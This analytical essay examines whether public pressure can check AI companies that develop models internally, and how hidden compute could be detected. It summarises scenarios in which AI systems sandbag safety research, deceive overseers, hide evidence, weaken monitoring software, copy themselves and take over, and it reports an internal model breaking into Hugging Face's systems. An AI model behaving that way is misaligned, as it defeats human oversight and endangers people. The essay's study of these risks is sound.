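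A question about human extinction would be a better test. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with September 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Without a reading from just before July, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase among liberals came from the incident. The lack of change among conservatives is some evidence that the incident was not the main cause, unless they heard less about it or took it less seriously.

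By September, other warnings about AI could have moved opinion even without the events of July. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from 18–21 September, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published the same week, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. By then, leaders of AI companies had begun to call for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, as Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes. British worry was also rising, after what YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* calls a series of warnings that week.

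The closest thing to an experiment is the focus groups reported in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a message, so researchers can see which parts persuade them. Engagious tested arguments for AI safety rules on liberal and conservative men and women in late July, then revised the script and tested it again in mid-August.

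In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. Participants who might have dismissed catastrophic risk as scaremongering now found it plausible, and many were horrified. Most had not heard of the incident beforehand.

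These groups were small, and Engagious was looking for messages that would build support for regulation. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, so the break-in may not explain the whole effect. Still, the finding weakens the third premise, because it suggests people can become concerned about a model they will never use if somebody tells them a concrete story about it. In August, weeks after the news broke, most participants had not heard the story.

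### Customers, reporters and courts

A company must be selling something for customers to restrain it by refusing to pay, but the product doesn't have to be the model they object to. Someone who dislikes what an AI company does with an internal system can cancel a subscription to its public chatbot, provided they know about the internal system.

Worried people mostly keep using AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of American adults using ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% between 2025 and 2026, while the share concerned about AI stayed at about half. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI. A consumer boycott would have to be very large to matter to companies that earn most of their money from business customers.

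Reporters and independent researchers depend more directly on release. Anyone with an account can test a public model, publish an alarming answer and invite others to reproduce it. Kwon and Casper add that companies often make real improvements once a problem in a released system becomes visible. To learn about a problem in an internal model, outsiders need a leak, an invitation or an accident with effects outside the company. Even after a leak, a reporter may be unable to test the model and have to rely on a description.

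Outside scrutiny can begin before a product is released. Kwon and Casper point out that nuclear inspectors work on site and that drug companies give regulators their trial protocols before testing begins. Regulators in those industries get information well before there is a product to review. The press and the public benefit only indirectly, through what the regulator publishes or does.

A lawsuit generally requires an injured person, and most people who could claim that AI injured them were using a product. Megan Garcia, for example, sued the chatbot company Character.AI after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used its service heavily. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case go ahead and treated the chatbot app as a product for some of her claims. A model that never leaves the company has no users who could bring such a case.

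There are two ways around this. If an escaped model damages a business's computers, the business could sue for negligence even if it was never a customer. And in any lawsuit that reaches discovery, when the parties must exchange evidence, lawyers may obtain internal documents, including some about unreleased models if a judge finds them relevant. But both routes are available only after harm has occurred. If an internal model is dangerous but hasn't harmed anyone, or is helping to build a successor that will be dangerous, probably nobody outside the company can show an injury.

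### Elections and legislation

Voters can vote against a politician who ignores a model they can't access, but they will probably do so only if they care about AI enough for it to compete with the other issues on the ballot. Visible harms are much more likely than hidden ones to make them care that much.

Before the US midterms of November 2026, concern about AI was common but not tied to either party. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Fortune described data centres as a prominent issue in major races. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Of these subjects, only data centres have much to do with internal models, and candidates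 talked about them because of electricity bills.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress. The newsletter Transformer wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided many contests outside some local races and ballot measures. But it judged that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did badly, groups campaigning for AI safety did well, and strong AI legislation had become much more likely. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

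A congressional committee can subpoena documents about models that a company has never released, so people who voted over their electricity bills may have helped elect a Congress that will ask about internal AI research. This is the best recent evidence against a strict version of the fourth premise, though so far it shows only that Congress has an opportunity to act. A new law would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and Trump has opposed a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage.

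Lawmakers can regulate AI without waiting for a product, by attaching duties to training a model, using it internally or building the data centre it runs on. Regulation in general has wide public support. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Rutgers University found that majorities in both parties favoured strict regulation, and a Gallup study with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, found that majorities supported independent expert testing. None of these questions was specifically about internal models, so politicians can cite the results in support of regulating such models, but the results put little pressure on them to do so.

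Limits on data centres would affect internal work most directly. Harici reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, backed a one-year moratorium on data centres, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March to halt new construction nationally. Sanders wanted time to understand the risks of AI and to protect working families.

A moratorium limits a company's total computing power, but the company still decides how to use it. If it values research above sales, it could respond to a shortage by serving fewer customers without cutting the computing power for its internal models. Public pressure for a moratorium would then slow deployment more than secret development.

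### Whether concern can backfire

That possibility is one form of a more general objection to relying on public concern. Patel thinks companies may come to fear a backlash over jobs, but that backlash would follow releases, not the private use of a model to build better AI. A company would then have a reason to stop releasing its best work, and that reason would grow stronger as people became angrier about products.

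Suppose a company has already trained a model and will use it for research in any case. It then gains from releasing the model only if

***V* > *C*<sub>released</sub> − *C*<sub>internal</sub>**

Here *V* is the profit from release after ordinary costs, *C*<sub>released</sub> is the expected cost of public anger, lawsuits and new rules if the company releases the model, and *C*<sub>internal</sub> is the same cost if it does not. As an invented example, let *V* be $5 billion, *C*<sub>released</sub> $4 billion and *C*<sub>internal</sub> $1 billion. Release then adds $3 billion in expected costs, which is less than the profit, so the company releases the model. If anger about products doubles *C*<sub>released</sub> to $8 billion, release adds $7 billion and the company keeps the model inside. If both costs rise by $4 billion instead, release still adds only $3 billion and the company still releases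 the model, although developing it has become less attractive.

Public concern therefore gives companies an incentive to hide AI development only to the extent that it focuses on released models alone. Making people less worried would remove that incentive, but so would making them equally worried about what companies do internally. In 2026, some public concern already extended beyond released models. Neighbours fought data centres regardless of what ran in them, and 74% of adults told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

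Patel's scenario is also a forecast. He says that AI has not yet automated white-collar jobs from end to end, as far as anyone can tell from the data. Companies kept releasing models throughout 2026 despite the polls. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, but its stated reason was the danger of cyberattack. If large job losses come, the incentive Patel describes could quickly become strong, particularly for a company that no longer needs the revenue.

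One reply is that people can infer from released systems what is coming, and many evidently do. Pew found that 71% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, well before the losses that Patel predicts. In Annenberg's spring survey, only 29% were worried about losing their own job or hours because of AI, so the wider pessimism reflects more than personal experience. More than four in ten liberals and conservatives were already concerned in 2023 that AI could end humanity, although no chatbot could do so that year. A truck driver from Minnesota told the Associated Press that he could picture driverless lorries running on the motorway around the clock, and he also mentioned *The Terminator*.

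This is good evidence that people worry about more than what they have used, but weaker evidence that they can keep track of internal models. The truck driver has a reasonable view of where AI is heading, but can't tell whether a company reached the next stage last month or will reach it in five years. That may be enough for someone to support regulation in general. Somebody deciding whether a particular model is safe to use in research next week needs to know much more, and so does a voter judging whether the company decided well.

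The other reply is that anger about products can also lead to laws that cover internal use. Engagious found some support for this in its first round of focus groups, where participants backed six proposed measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. These included government testing, compulsory incident reports and a way to shut an AI down in a crisis, all of which could apply before release. Conservatives who disliked "more regulation" were more receptive to these specific rules. A politician could therefore win votes for an incident-reporting law by talking about children and jobs, and the law could still require a company to report an accident with a secret model.

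Worry about AI products may already have led to laws that address internal use. Kwon and Casper note that California and New York have both passed frontier AI laws that explicitly mention internal use, but they do not show that worry about products was the reason. They also cite a federal bill, introduced in September 2025, that lists loss of control and scheming by AI among the risks to evaluate, yet by their reading could be enforced only against systems that a company releases.

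## Scenarios of AI development kept from the public

Public pressure and reporting laws would be hardest to apply if a company used AI to build better AI, let the new systems build the next ones, and told almost nobody. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and a very fast version of it an intelligence explosion. As far as outsiders know, no company has gone through one in secret. A detailed scenario, two essays and a policy report, all from 2025, try to work out how this could happen. They cannot prove that it will, but they describe the steps, some of which can be given a first check against events up to December 2026.

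### Who knows what, month by month

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher and Lifland is a highly ranked forecaster. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They meant the story as a prediction but hoped it would not come true.

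The plot depends on how much AI speeds up OpenBrain's research. The authors measure this with a multiplier, *m*. If *m* is 3, the company's algorithms improve as much in one week as they would in three weeks without AI. But the authors attribute only about half of ordinary AI progress to better algorithms. The other half comes from more computing power, which grows at its normal pace in the story. Overall progress is therefore faster by a factor of roughly

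***s* = (1 + *m*) / 2**

With a multiplier of 10, for example, AI improves about five times as fast as normal.

| Date | Best internal model | Multiplier | White House | Public | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Has OpenBrain's word that Agent-1 refuses malicious requests | Gets Agent-1 | Steals some algorithmic secrets |
| January–February 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Gets a briefing on Agent-2 | Still has Agent-1 and a cheaper version of it | Knows of Agent-2 through spies, then steals it |
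| March–May 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Sees an early version of Agent-3 | Has neither Agent-2 nor Agent-3 | Has one spy left in the project |
| June–August 2027 | Agent-3 | 10, then 25 | Makes plans for a conflict with China and for an AI that escapes control | Gets Agent-3-mini, a weaker version | Learns Agent-3's design, then loses its last spy |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Has OpenBrain's word that its systems are obedient | Does not know that Agent-4 exists | Is two months behind |
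| October 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Sets up a joint committee with OpenBrain | Reads about Agent-4 in a newspaper | Joins calls for a pause |

In *AI 2027*, serious secrecy begins with Agent-2. OpenBrain's safety team finds that the model could probably hack into other servers and copy itself there if it escaped. The company gives this danger as its reason for not releasing the model, though it also wants to focus on using Agent-2 for research. According to a note in the scenario, the people who know Agent-2's full abilities are 200 OpenBrain staff, only ten of whom work on alignment, and 50 government officials. Several of these insiders are spying for China.

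In the AI 2027 scenario, Congress does not know about OpenBrain's unreleased models. AI 2027 argues that Congress and the courts would know too little to stop the company, and would be too slow, too divided or too deferential to the President. Britain's AI testing institute does not know about the models either. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with the institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as release to outsiders.

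In AI 2027, the public is no further behind in months than it has been in real life. Agent-3-mini comes out four months after Agent-3 first exists, and newspapers report on Agent-4 about a month after it appears. But with a multiplier of 50, overall progress is about 25 times as fast as normal, so that one month is equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. AI 2027 adds that this pace could not last long, because research would soon reach the limits of what can be discovered with the existing approach.

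In the AI 2027 scenario, released products also mislead people. In May 2027 most politicians, academics and journalists still underestimate AI, partly because they haven't used the newest models and partly because superintelligence sounds like science fiction. After the release of Agent-3-mini, sceptics point to what it cannot do, while Agent-3 is already doing most of OpenBrain's research. By then the public dislikes OpenBrain (25% approve and 60% disapprove), but mainly because people expect AI to take their jobs.

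### What the leak changes

In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. It does better at some alignment research when they add random noise to the model, as if it had been using some of its ability to do that work badly. Tools that read its internal activity also suggest that it is thinking about deception and AI takeover at odd moments. The researchers write a memo, and in October someone leaks it to the *New York Times*.

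The reaction is enormous. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign allies learn that they have been seeing obsolete models, and 20% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem. The White House, already nervous, puts government officials on a committee with OpenBrain's leaders to oversee the company. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings.

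In the first ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 works out what evidence would make the committee stop and ensures that none appears. Most Americans want negotiations with China, but the President refuses because the United States is winning. Then excellent new products arrive, the economy booms, and people who still warn about AI look foolish. The public gets Agent-5 in mid-2028, months after humans lost their last realistic chance of control. In 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone.

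In the second ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down because of public pressure and its own fears. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times as much expertise. They question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them telling contradictory lies, and persuade the company to shut the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, but humans can read its reasoning. By February 2028, its successor Safer-3 reaches a factor of 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent's model. Humans stay in control, although a small group of executives and officials holds most of the power.

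Both endings contain the same leak and public anger, and only two committee members vote differently. In the story, then, public concern can tip a close decision but not force one. Even this may be too hopeful, because the authors wrote the first ending as the more plausible continuation and only afterwards looked for a way humans might keep control from the same starting point. They also think it very plausible that nobody would catch a model like Agent-4, in which case there would be no memo to leak.

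### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Kokotajlo made the underlying argument directly in his AI Futures Project essay on training artificial general intelligence (AGI) in secret. By AGI he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. His reasoning has six steps:

1. There is a good chance that a company will train AGI before 2030.
2. By default, only a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff will know about it for some months. The leaders will try to extend this period while the system builds its successors. They will need fewer people than earlier secret projects did, because AI will do much of the work.
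3. The company will tell the President. If it did not, a whistleblower might alarm him into closing the project. A President who already knows is more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor.
4. A few dozen people will therefore have to judge whether the AI is safe, and an equally small group of executives and officials will decide which of their worries to act on. The White House will consult few outside experts, because each of them could leak.
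5. These people will probably end up with a misaligned AI that they believe to be aligned. Developers can find and fix some faults, but others cause the system to hide the fault. Once AI is more capable than its makers and has wide access to their systems, a single fault of the second kind could be catastrophic.
6. If the AI does work as intended, the people who control it will have unprecedented power, and they could use it to take over the government.

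The last two steps are meant to show that secrecy is bad whether or not the technical work succeeds. In the sixth, Kokotajlo suggests that even leaders who aren't villains might fear that if they gave up power, they would be tried for risks they had taken earlier, and might ask their AI how to avoid that.

The fifth step has the least support. Kokotajlo compares AI with rocketry, where rockets still explode even though engineers have well-understood physics and detailed simulations. AI developers have no comparable theory of what goals a given kind of training will produce. The comparison is a good reason to expect faults, but not to expect that a small team will miss the worst of them. Kokotajlo also gives rough percentages for different kinds of misalignment, but they add up to only 95% and two refer to categories missing from his list, so readers cannot use them to check his conclusion.

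He also wrote that the second step could fail if AGI had to learn from millions of customers during training, because the company could not then hide it. He doubted that this would be necessary.

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness about AI progress. He thought that announcing progress would make rivals race harder, and that the winner would be someone who neglected safety or used AI to seize power. He changed his mind partly because rivals now seem to be racing about as hard as they can, so an announcement would add little. He also thinks the Chinese government would probably find out anyway, as the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project even though Congress did not. Finally, he argues that the public could know what a system can do, and scientists could study it, without letting anyone, including terrorists, download the model.

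He also stopped believing that the best protection against a bad group with AGI was for a good group to develop it first. He came to think that even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse the power it would bring, and that there was a real alternative in which no group gained so much power.

Readers of the AI Futures Project essay found gaps in its argument. One pointed out that American companies do not spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. If a company had to publish its internal test scores and let researchers use its models, competitors could learn which research directions work, attract investment more easily and train models on the outputs. Another reader replied that the important question was whether a company with a longer lead would spend more on safety. In that reader's view, the industry and its investors mostly know what is happening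 already, but the wider public lacks credible information and can dismiss what it hears as hype.

The first reader found this fairly persuasive but put the chance that public pressure would reduce spending on safety at between 2% and 20%. Companies might, for instance, spend more on avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity than on preventing a loss of control. No data supports this figure, but it is one of the few attempts to estimate the chance that public concern could do harm.

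A third reader doubted that secrecy would hide much, reasoning that everyone knew what AI still lacked, such as memory and the ability to complete long tasks, so a company that was months ahead had presumably made progress on those. This reasoning can predict the direction of progress, but it predicts the speed less reliably, since public models alone did not reveal the acceleration at Anthropic.

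The most fundamental objection was that disclosure might only move power from one small group to another. If a company told the President everything, he could take control. The company could instead ask the public what the AI should value, but no voting system could reliably combine billions of people's preferences. Kokotajlo's proposal would let more people criticise the decisions, but he concedes that the same small group would still make them.

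### Paying for a secret project and staffing it

Kokotajlo says little about how a company could afford to keep its best product off the market. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, another 2025 essay, discusses this in more detail. Its author thought companies rarely had internal models much better than their public ones, and asked what could change that.

A company might keep an AI system from the public because the system is more valuable for doing research than as a product. It might also worry that a rival country could steal a model capable of automating research and catch up quickly. It might want to hide its progress from competitors, who could respond by racing harder. Government officials might demand secrecy for military reasons, or the company might hide its work for fear that the government would shut it down, slow it down or nationalise it.

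The usual objection is that hundreds of employees cannot keep a secret. One reply is that most of the workers would be AIs. A dictatorship protecting a weapons project might confine its scientists, record their conversations and interrogate them regularly, but this would be expensive and make them less productive. A company can do all of this to AI workers cheaply, and can also erase their memories.

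A small group of senior scientists could then direct thousands of AI workers. The company could move junior researchers to other projects, because a wave of departures would attract attention. AI could monitor staff computers for signs of whistleblowing, and the company could keep likely whistleblowers away from sensitive work. It could also give each employee an AI assistant that reveals only what that person needs to know. One reviewer of the essay thought companies would respect their employees' wishes more than the scenario assumes and would be slow to reorganise. The author accepted the point but thought it would make little difference if senior leaders were determined.

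Raising money for secret AI development is harder. The essay's estimates of the cost of an intelligence explosion range from $70 million to $2 trillion, which mostly shows how uncertain the cost is. Its main case is $10–100 billion. Private investors have funded projects of this size before, including a $54 billion gas project in Australia, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. But investors in a gas field know what they are buying, whereas a company with a secret AI would have to persuade investors without showing the public its best work.

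A company developing frontier AI in secret could keep selling weaker models, or give a few very profitable customers, such as trading firms, limited access to stronger ones. This looks easier now than in 2025, since Anthropic's annualised revenue falls within the essay's main range. But it would work only while the company's public models kept up with its rivals' models.

Even if an employee spoke out, people might not listen. The author expects the public to dismiss a post about an AI that speeds up research as more hype, and to take evidence of actual harm more seriously. Readers suggested that a whistleblower should bring internal messages or records of the AI at work, which made the author somewhat more optimistic. Another reader pointed out that a company could protect itself by spreading false leaks until nobody believed a true one.

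The author considers a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning." One reader thought even this was too strong, arguing that such an explosion seemed to require a sudden jump in ability, whereas AI had so far improved steadily. The reader added that competition reduced the reward for being slightly ahead, because cheap models could do much of the work of expensive ones, and that the evidence to date was mostly against secret development being likely.

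The author replied that steady progress inside a company could look like a jump from outside. Suppose a company releases a new model every 2.5 months. If the length of tasks its models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, each release can do tasks about 1.6 times as long as the last. If research speeds up until that length doubles every month, each release can do tasks 5.7 times as long, though insiders see no sudden change. A secret explosion therefore doesn't require a jump, but the reader's point about competition still stands.

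### Loss of control and undetected power

The fourth work, Apollo Research's report on internal deployment, describes two ways secret use of AI could end badly. In the first, Stix and colleagues imagine a company that tells an AI system to improve AI research. The system cuts training costs by two thirds, so the company gives it more computing power and more freedom. It then meets obstacles such as ethics reviews, legal questions and people who want to change its goal. Whenever getting around one of these speeds up its progress, training rewards the behaviour. Eventually the system seeks power routinely and hides this from its developers. It might copy itself, weaken the software that monitors it or sabotage safety research. It may be running throughout the company by the time anyone notices.

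The report illustrates the speed of such research with a short calculation. It assumes that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, and that AI raises this factor to 9. The time *t*, in years, needed for a normal year's improvement is then given by

**9^*t* = 3, so *t* = ½**

Stix and colleagues describe a company that triples its rate of progress, but their figures amount to a doubling. The computing power needed falls by a factor of 9 a year instead of the normal 3, and since 9 is 3 × 3, the company makes two normal years of progress in one. That corresponds to a multiplier of 2 in *AI 2027*. A true tripling would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of 27 a year, and a normal year's improvement would take four months instead of six. The company is therefore progressing well below the speeds at which Kokotajlo and his colleagues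 expect humans to lose track.

In the second scenario, the AI does what it is told, and the danger comes from the people who control it. If a company's AI improves mainly through better software, the company needs no new data centres, and outsiders lose one of the few visible signs of progress. An executive and a few trusted researchers could have sole access to the best system. A traditional coup needs many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or reveal the plan. With AI that is better than top experts at persuasion, military planning and hacking, a small group might be able to seize power without them.

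Stix and colleagues add that this could happen without anyone planning it. A government could come to depend on one company's AI for its most important work and gradually lose the ability to overrule the company. Workers would also lose influence, because a strike would do little harm to a company with an AI workforce. This extends the problem from consumers to employees, who are among the few people able to pressure a company over a model it never sells.

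The four works disagree about the government's role. Kokotajlo expects the President to know the secret and help keep it, so telling the White House would not solve the problem, because it would give the company a powerful protector. The second Apollo scenario is worse if officials know nothing, so telling the White House might prevent a coup by the company. Which view is right depends on whether the officials who are told answer to anyone else who has the information.

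### How the authors' views have changed

*AI 2027* depicts AGI arriving in 2027, which its authors considered the single most likely year when they published it, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035. In July 2025 they updated their model, and their median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers became a year and a half later. In November they added a note saying they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive.

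Lifland explained the choice of timeline in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). It was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing, and they wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true as a whole. If 2027 passes without an Agent-4, the timing forecast will have been wrong, but the account of who would know what could still be right about a later year.

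Kokotajlo and Larsen's recommendations have changed more than their fears. In his 2025 essay, Kokotajlo mostly asked companies to disclose what they were doing, although he also said that a serious slowdown would need international agreement. By July 2026, such an agreement had become their main demand. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan, presented by Larsen, for the United States and China to verify each other's slowdown, so that the move to superintelligence takes perhaps a decade rather than a year. Larsen said the world was on track for a "really scary status quo". Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that he does not expect researchers to solve alignment in time under current conditions.

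### The forecasts and events up to December 2026

| Forecast | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A company withholds a model as too dangerous in January 2027 (*AI 2027*) | Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, but published its test results |
| The public gets a weaker version of an internal model (*AI 2027*) | Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with reduced abilities |
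| Companies release fewer models as internal use becomes more valuable (Stix and colleagues) | Companies continued to release models every few months |
| Leaders hide their most capable systems (AI Futures Project) | OpenAI and Anthropic announced mathematical results from unreleased models |
| News about a dangerous internal model causes a huge backlash (*AI 2027*) | An unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, with no clear effect on national polls |

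The forecasts were least accurate about publicity. They gave good reasons for a company to hide a powerful model, but in 2026 companies boasted about such models. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis impresses investors and future employees even if nobody can buy the model that produced it. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* came closest, because it listed hiring and fundraising among the reasons companies build in public. But it assumed that a company would have to release a product to get these benefits, and an announcement has turned out to provide some of them.

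Company leaders also warned the public about AI and called for a slowdown. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they would stay quiet for fear of being shut down, though a general warning is much less damaging to a company than showing outsiders a particular model's faults.

None of this refutes the prediction of later secrecy. All four works expect the strongest reasons for secrecy to arise when AI can do most of a company's research. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain still releases its best models in 2026. Only Stix and colleagues forecast a change that should be visible this early, a tapering off of releases, and even they gave no date. The events of 2026 show that companies do not hide everything, but this does not rule out hidden models, because a well-hidden model leaves no trace.

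The speed-up in research is roughly on the scenario's schedule. In the scenario, Agent-1 doubles the pace of algorithmic progress by the end of 2026, which makes overall progress about 1.5 times as fast as normal. The estimate for Anthropic, including its internal models, was about 1.9 times. By the scenario's formula, that would require algorithmic progress to be 2.8 times as fast as normal, close to the 3 times that OpenBrain reaches in January 2027. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's scores may have risen faster partly through extra computing power, but it gives no reason to think that the scenario exaggerated the early stages.

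The works were also right that outsiders would be unable to examine the strongest models. Mathematicians can check a published proof written by one of these models, but a correct proof does not show whether the model would deceive its developers. A few invited testers, such as METR, know more than the public, but the companies choose the testers and can redact their reports.

As a result, the public is in a position that none of the four works describes. In *AI 2027*, people know nothing about Agent-4 until the leak. In 2026, the actual public knew that stronger models existed and had seen some of their best work, but had to trust the companies about the risks. This should make whistleblowers somewhat more credible, because an employee's claim that an internal model is far ahead of the public ones is harder to dismiss when the company has just announced that such a model solved a famous problem.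 The announcement does not help anyone judge a claim that the model is unsafe.

The government's role has also differed from the forecasts. As Kokotajlo expected, the White House became involved before Congress had passed any major law, but it protected AI companies less reliably than he imagined. In June 2026 the administration placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, which suggests that a company cannot count on the President's support just by keeping him informed.

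The muted reaction to the Hugging Face break-in is the result hardest to reconcile with the hope that a leak would be enough to fix the situation. The leaked memo might get a stronger reaction, because few people had heard of Hugging Face, whereas according to the fictional memo, Agent-4 could automate most white-collar jobs, at a time when AI already does a quarter of the remote work that existed in 2024. The memo also reaches people who are angry about AI for other reasons. But weeks after news of the break-in, most of Engagious's participants had still not heard of it. Agent-4 makes a year of algorithmic progress in a week, so a public that took several weeks to notice would be reacting to a model the company had already replaced.

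## Whether a frontier AI project can stay secret

An established AI company can hide a new model more easily than an unknown group can hide a whole project. OpenAI and Anthropic openly run enormous numbers of chips, so one more model on those chips looks no different from outside. A group with no declared AI work also has to hide the chips, the buildings and the electricity. Most research on detection deals with such groups, because governments would have to find them to enforce a treaty limiting AI. But the scenarios of secret development mostly involve established companies, and the same detection methods reveal much less about them.

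### What each channel reveals

| Channel | That a project exists | How capable its model is | What the model is used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who talk | Yes | Yes, if they know the model and bring evidence | Yes, if they work with it |
| Chip purchases | Often | A rough idea at best | No |
| Data centres and power demand | Usually, if the site is large | A rough idea at best | Only whether it is training, with a meter on site |
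| Investors and company accounts | Sometimes | Only if the company shows investors the model | Rarely |
| Rivals | Often | Sometimes, through people they hire | Sometimes |
| Foreign spies | Yes | Yes, with good access | Yes, with good access |

Spies can learn as much as staff, but they report to a government that usually keeps quiet, so the public depends mainly on staff for information. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), notes that a data centre involves many kinds of people, from AI researchers to cooling technicians and hardware vendors. Most of them could reveal only that a large computer exists. Far fewer know what a model can do, and they often hold shares in the company, which gives them a reason to keep quiet. Some talk anyway, like the employees who described unreleased models to Mills in November.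 The law protects some of those who go to the authorities.

Chip purchases leave records with manufacturers and suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses counts from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house only 15% of the chips, partly because it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

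Knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell you who uses it, because AI companies rent much of their computing power. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it. Buyers can also lie. The Cipher Brief describes reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek obtained thousands of banned Nvidia chips through servers bought for phantom data centres in South-East Asia. By the time journalists exposed this in December 2025, DeepSeek was reportedly already training its next model on the chips.

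Even an honest purchase can be hard to interpret. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that High-Flyer, the finance firm behind DeepSeek, once held more chips than all but four other Chinese companies could match, all big technology firms. That made High-Flyer an unusual buyer, but observers could not tell from its chip holdings that it would produce a leading language model.

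Investors in a private company may get a demonstration, usually under a confidentiality agreement. A publicly traded company has to publish audited accounts, which show what it spends on data centres but not what its models can do. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests comparing a company's computing power with what its public products need, since a large surplus would point to heavy internal use. But outsiders don't have the figures, and a company could make its public models very efficient and use the rest of its chips internally.

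AI companies learn a good deal about their competitors from the people they hire. California, where many of the leading companies have their headquarters, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. A new employee can tell a company roughly how far ahead their former employer is, but the company gains little by telling the public.

Foreign spies may learn even more about a secret project. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* mentions an attack on a top US technology company's AI data centre in which attackers stole intellectual property. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that, for cultural and economic reasons, AI companies cannot adopt the security culture that superintelligence requires. Espionage would remain a threat even with better computer security. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, predicts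 that human spies will become more important as AI floods other sources of intelligence with noise and disinformation.

### Searching for hidden data centres

The size of a site largely determines whether anyone can find it. Researchers measure size in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A program that searches satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that level. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owners actively conceal them.

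A project can also spread its chips across sites that each train their own copy of the model and occasionally exchange updates. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, asks whether electricity companies could find such sites. The smallest site in the analysis has 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty would leave unregistered. It draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes, and unlike most businesses it draws nearly as much at night as during the day. Among 796 larger buildings with measured demand, only 0.8% had such a steady load. An electricity company could therefore pick out a site quite easily if it has its own meter.

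A careful operator would put the chips behind the meter of a larger customer. Parshall assumes that this customer must use at least five times as much power as the chips do. Training a model with 10²⁷ calculations in two years at a single site would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, and only about fifty industrial sites in the United States could mask that. Small sites have many more possible hosts, but the project then needs a lot of them, and inspectors only have to find one. If a project has *k* sites and inspectors check a random fraction *f* of the possible hosts, their chance of finding at least one is

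**P = 1 − (1 − f)^k**

Checking 3% of the hosts gives a 95% chance of catching a project with 100 sites, but only a 26% chance of catching one with ten. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios a 95% chance of catching a project would take roughly as many inspections as the US workplace-safety agency carries out, about 30,000 a year.

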